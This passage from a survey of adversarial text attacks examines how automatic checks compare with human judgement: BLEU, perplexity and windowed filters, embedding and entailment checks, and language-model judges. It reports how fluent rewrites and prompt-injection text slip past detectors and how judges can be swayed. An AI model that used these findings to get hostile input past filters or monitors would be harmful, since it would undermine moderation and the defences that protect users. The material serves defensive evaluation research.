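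Retraining does not replace filters, since a detector trained only on fluent comments may still be vulnerable to misspellings or nonsense phrases. Retraining also does not stop an attacker from adapting. CogniDir was tested on the same malicious comments before and after retraining, and nobody revised them to fool the new version. An attacker could look for remaining weaknesses by building comments around the retrained detector's most influential words, as Ahmed and Spezzano did with ordinary detectors.

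## Do automatic scores agree with human readers?

Tong and colleagues had people check a sample of their generated comments, but many claims that adversarial text is fluent, relevant or faithful are based on automatic scores. These scores take little computation, and an attack can use them during its search. When independent researchers showed the texts to readers, the scores often predicted the readers' judgments poorly.

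### BLEU and the advantage of bland writing

Researchers developed BLEU to compare machine translations with human ones. It finds $p_n$, the share of a text's $n$-word runs that also appear in a reference text, and combines the results for runs of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

$B$ lowers the score of a text that is shorter than the reference, and is otherwise 1.

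*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how a small edit can change meaning by turning Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" into "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" The new line keeps seven of the eight words and scores 0.71 against the original. "May I liken you to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but scores only 0.37.

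The tests of Malcom used BLEU differently, comparing each comment with a large set of human comments, so the score measures how common the wording is. If "I love this show" appears in the reference set, a generator that writes it under every article gets a perfect score. A fan who writes "Zellweger was robbed of that part" scores zero if no reference comment contains any of its four-word sequences. This is why Malcom's comments could score higher than real ones.

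BLEU would make a bad input filter because a platform that deleted low-scoring comments would remove original remarks and keep stock phrases.

### Perplexity filters and trained detectors

Repetitive text can get a good perplexity score, since "I love it I love it I love it" becomes predictable after the first few words. Slang can be hard to predict even when its intended readers find it natural.

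To build a filter, a defender calculates the perplexity of many ordinary texts and picks a threshold that, for example, only 1% of them exceed. That false-alarm rate applies only to similar writing. A threshold chosen on news reports would probably flag much more than 1% of text messages.

Perplexity also averages over the whole text, so a short odd passage can go unnoticed. Suppose 90 tokens of a 100-token message have an average negative log-likelihood of 3, and the other ten, the odd passage, average 8. The overall average is 3.5, so the perplexity is 33, compared with 20 for the ordinary part alone. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately, and the odd passage alone has a perplexity of about 2,980.

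Sultana and colleagues tested both kinds of filter at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On one collection of spam, the ordinary filter missed 66.5% of the prompt-injection attacks against Llama, while the windowed filter missed 7%. But the windowed filter missed between 97.8% and 100% of the fluent rewrites from Dynamic Deceptor. That is about as well as chance, since flagging 1% of texts at random would miss 99%.

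A trained detector learns from examples of human and generated text, and flags a new text if it estimates a high enough probability that the text was generated. It can use patterns unrelated to predictability, such as phrases that a generator overuses. The detectors for Malcom's comments and for Korean news comments differed widely in accuracy. Both learned from labelled examples of generated comments, which a defender may not have for a new attack.

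The language models that Sultana and colleagues used to detect manipulation also wrongly flagged some unaltered texts. GPT-4o flagged 21% to 32% of unaltered tweets and toxic comments, but at most 12% of political claims and 8% of spam messages. Informal writing may not explain this difference, because spam messages are often informal too, and Llama wrongly flagged up to 30% of the political claims. All the unaltered texts were spam, abuse or false claims, so the rates for harmless comments could be different.

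### Why opposites have similar embeddings

A sentence embedding represents a text as a list of numbers. Cosine similarity measures whether two such lists, $u$ and $v$, point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose an embedding has four numbers, three for a review's subject and one for its tone. A favourable review might have the embedding $(2, 2, 2, 1)$ and a hostile review of the same film $(2, 2, 2, -1)$. Their similarity is 0.85, because they differ only in tone. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, but opposite statements still tend to share a subject and most of their words, as did the two sentences calling a project a complete success and a complete failure.

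This affects real attacks such as TextFooler, which checks the similarity of both words and sentences. Morris and colleagues found that it had still changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which is reasonable because the new phrase is negative.

A platform cannot use this check as an attacker does, because it receives only the rewrite. It could compare new posts with false claims it has already identified, but it might then also remove truthful corrections.

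### What an entailment model misses

Roth and colleagues used an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another, to reject contradictory paraphrases. This check misses changes of sentiment that involve no contradiction. For example, changing "The soup was cold" to "The soup was cold, as gazpacho should be" turns a complaint into approval. Requiring each sentence to imply the other would catch this, because the original does not imply that the soup was gazpacho. The stricter rule would also reject harmless additions, such as the day of the meal.

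Even a perfect test of whether two texts mean the same thing would not guarantee that they have the same correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes modern English from Shakespearean English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

An entailment model used as an input filter could flag comments that contradict an article, but if the article is false, the most useful comments are likely to contradict it.

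### Matching the checks to human judgement

Morris and colleagues tested whether readers agreed with the checks in two word-swapping attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had changed the classifier's label and collected ten answers per text on Mechanical Turk. Workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

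The researchers wanted an average score of at least 4, meaning "agree", but TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals.

They then asked workers about pairs of words and about texts produced under different similarity thresholds, to find the point where people agreed that the meaning was preserved. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9 and set the minimum between whole sentences at 0.98. They also rejected any swap that introduced an error the grammar checker detected. The table compares TextFooler's results under the original checks with its results under the stricter ones.

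| Data | Meaning rating, original checks | Meaning rating, strict checks | Success, original checks | Success, strict checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (inference) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (inference) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

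Success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the word threshold. When the researchers removed that threshold and kept the other checks, success rose to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar check raised success by less than two points.

Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because a threshold that excludes most bad swaps also keeps the attack from trying some good ones. The thresholds also suit attacks that change only a few words. A whole-sentence paraphrase could keep the meaning and still score well below 0.98, so the experiment by Morris and colleagues cannot show how far the success of a rewriting attack would drop.

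### Asking readers for the label

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about nine word-swapping attacks. They recruited 200 through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and the rest through university networks and social media. The questionnaire drew on more than 3,000 film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first judged five altered and five unaltered reviews, without seeing two versions of the same review.

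Participants gave 71.86% of the altered reviews the correct sentiment label, and the paper concludes that the other 28.14% had effectively changed class. But participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks probably account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

Readers chose the correct label only 55.4% of the time for reviews altered by the BAE or CLARE attack, which is little better than guessing. For reviews altered by TextFooler, they chose it 85.9% of the time, close to the result for unaltered reviews.

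TextFooler's good result does not necessarily contradict its poor ratings from Morris and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. A word swap can change a review's meaning without changing its sentiment, as when "excellent acting" becomes "excellent costumes". For sentiment classifiers, the stricter thresholds may therefore have removed many texts that still had their correct label, though even a small change of meaning can matter in fact-checking.

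### Which texts looked altered?

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked participants whether a person had written each text or a computer had altered it. They suspected 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the unaltered ones. Morris and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in 2,000 judgements of film reviews, where workers recognised 57.0% of TextFooler's texts and wrongly suspected 18.6% of the real ones. A moderator who removed everything that looked altered would therefore also remove about a fifth of genuine reviews.

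Participants were more suspicious of altered reviews that they found unclear. They suspected 86.8% of those whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". Neither perplexity nor a grammar checker measures clarity directly.

The evidence on grammar is confusing. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants said the attacks had introduced errors in 40.6% of cases, while an automatic checker found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts. The researchers also report that participants were less suspicious of texts with grammar errors and noticed fewer errors when more words had changed.

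These last two results are surprising, and a mix-up in the answers could explain them. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "no" meant it contained errors. The published table gives a suspicion rate of 44.6% under "yes" and 73.0% under "no". If those headings are the answers to that question, people were more suspicious of texts with errors, as one would expect. The gap between 40.6% and 17.7% would remain, because it comes from a separate question about errors the attack had added.

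The survey covered only attacks that swap individual words. Language models that rewrite whole sentences should produce fewer awkward words, so the 60% suspicion rate may not apply to their output.

### When human judgement reversed the ranking

The 2024 InCrediblAE contest compared six teams' attacks on misinformation classifiers. Przybyła and colleagues ranked the teams by BODEGA score, which combines label changes with automatic measures of similarity, and then had people check the meaning of some of the texts.

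The check covered 100 successful texts from each team, all from the fact-checking task and aimed at a RoBERTa classifier that had already been trained on adversarial text. Two people, one from a competing team and one from the organisers, compared each new text with its original and decided whether it kept the meaning, changed it or made no sense. A third person settled disagreements.

Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

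$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they agreed 76% of the time.

The published ranking averages scores over 15 combinations of task and classifier, but people judged texts from only one. The table therefore uses the automatic scores for that combination. The last column is the share of labels changed times the share of successful texts that kept their meaning.

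| Team and main method | Labels changed | Semantic similarity | BODEGA score | Meaning kept, according to people | Label changed and meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners (BeamAttack): word swaps and deletions | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact: word swaps | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz: look-alike characters, split words | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
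| Palöri: word swaps | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP: word swaps, altered characters | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI: look-alike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |

The two teams with the highest BODEGA scores had the lowest human scores. This is partly because a BODEGA score rises when a team changes more labels, while the annotators judged only texts that had changed a label. The last column adjusts for this, and the same two teams still rank lowest. The semantic score correctly ranked SINAI first but ranked TextTrojaners second, although only 7% of TextTrojaners' texts kept their meaning.

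Fact-checking is a particularly hard case for automatic scores because changing a single year can reverse the correct label, and the organisers chose it for that reason. Automatic scores would probably agree more closely with human readers on partisan news, where one wrong year seldom changes an article's slant.

The human test also had a gap, because it measured whether the text kept its meaning but not whether it read naturally. SINAI replaced letters with similar-looking characters, such as "l" with "1". Readers could still understand the words, but a filter that converts such characters back to ordinary letters could undo much of the attack. Przybyła and colleagues note that real readers might also distrust a post with oddly shaped letters.

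In the later paper *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, the TREPAT team cite this mismatch in the contest as their reason for asking linguists to compare rewrites.

### Language models as judges

Language models can detect reversals of meaning that embeddings miss. In one favourable test, a model agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The test comes from *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which studies rewordings that make language models hallucinate. The annotators and a Gemini model judged whether 150 rewordings kept the original meaning. Gemini's kappa was 0.68 with one annotator and 0.64 with the other, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.63.

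Those 150 examples were a random sample, so they do not show how the judge would perform on texts an attack had selected to pass it.

Using a different judge for the final test helps. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) describes a small model that rewrites summaries so that a classifier attributes them to a chosen language model. GPT-5.6 Terra, a judge not used in training, compared 720 rewrites with the news articles they summarised. It rated 37.1% as faithful or having only minor problems, compared with 75.4% for the larger system the small model learned from.

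The small model's success rate was 69.3% for all its rewrites and 70.6% for those that passed the judge, so success did not depend on getting the facts wrong. But only 37.1% of the rewrites passed, which means that about 26% of all rewrites (37.1% × 70.6%) both passed and achieved the attacker's aim. The 26% figure is uncertain because nobody compared this judge's decisions with those of people.

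Language models used as judges can also be easy to influence. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) shows a minimal change to a text raising its score from 9.3 to 10, and finds that a judge's robustness depends heavily on the choice of model and the wording of its instructions. A study that uses a language model as judge should therefore report the model and its instructions, and test the judge on a sample of successful attacks that people have labelled.

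### Are automatic checks enough to compare attacks?

Morris and colleagues make the best case for automatic checks. An attack can report more successes because it searches better or because it accepts worse texts, and we can tell which only if the attacks being compared use the same checks. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack, but its checks were also looser. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same checks, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% under the loose checks and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones), but it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

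Human ratings also depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues found that people call two sentences "similar" when the sentences share many words, even if the meanings differ. Even with their clearer question, only about five of the ten workers typically chose the same point on the scale. An automatic check applies the same test to every attack, and other researchers can repeat it exactly.

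Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that automatic checks cannot replace people unless the target system has no effect on people. A hateful message altered to evade a classifier has failed if people no longer read it as hateful, whatever label the classifier gives it. Other evaluations support their doubts. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) combined automatic scores with human judgements and found that most attacks fooled the classifier, but often made the text unnatural or changed its correct label. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2023) calls the usual checks on meaning and grammar "highly insufficient" for detecting invalid word swaps.

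Fixed checks work well for comparing search methods that choose from the same kinds of edit. GeneticAttack and TextFooler both replace words with near-synonyms, so a weakness in the checks should affect them about equally. Under the strict checks, people rated their texts almost the same, at 4.11 and 4.06. The InCrediblAE teams also had identical automatic scoring, but they used very different edits, and the scores overrated word swaps far more than character swaps. Comparing a word-swapping attack with a paraphraser trained to pass the checks could mislead in the same way.

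A claim about how often an attack produces real errors requires a human check, but people can judge a random sample of the successes instead of every text. If an attack succeeds 80% of the time and people judge 60 of 100 sampled successes to be valid, the estimated rate of real errors is 60% of 80%, or 48%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Morris and colleagues paid workers six cents per judgement. At that rate, ten judgements on each of 100 texts would cost $60.
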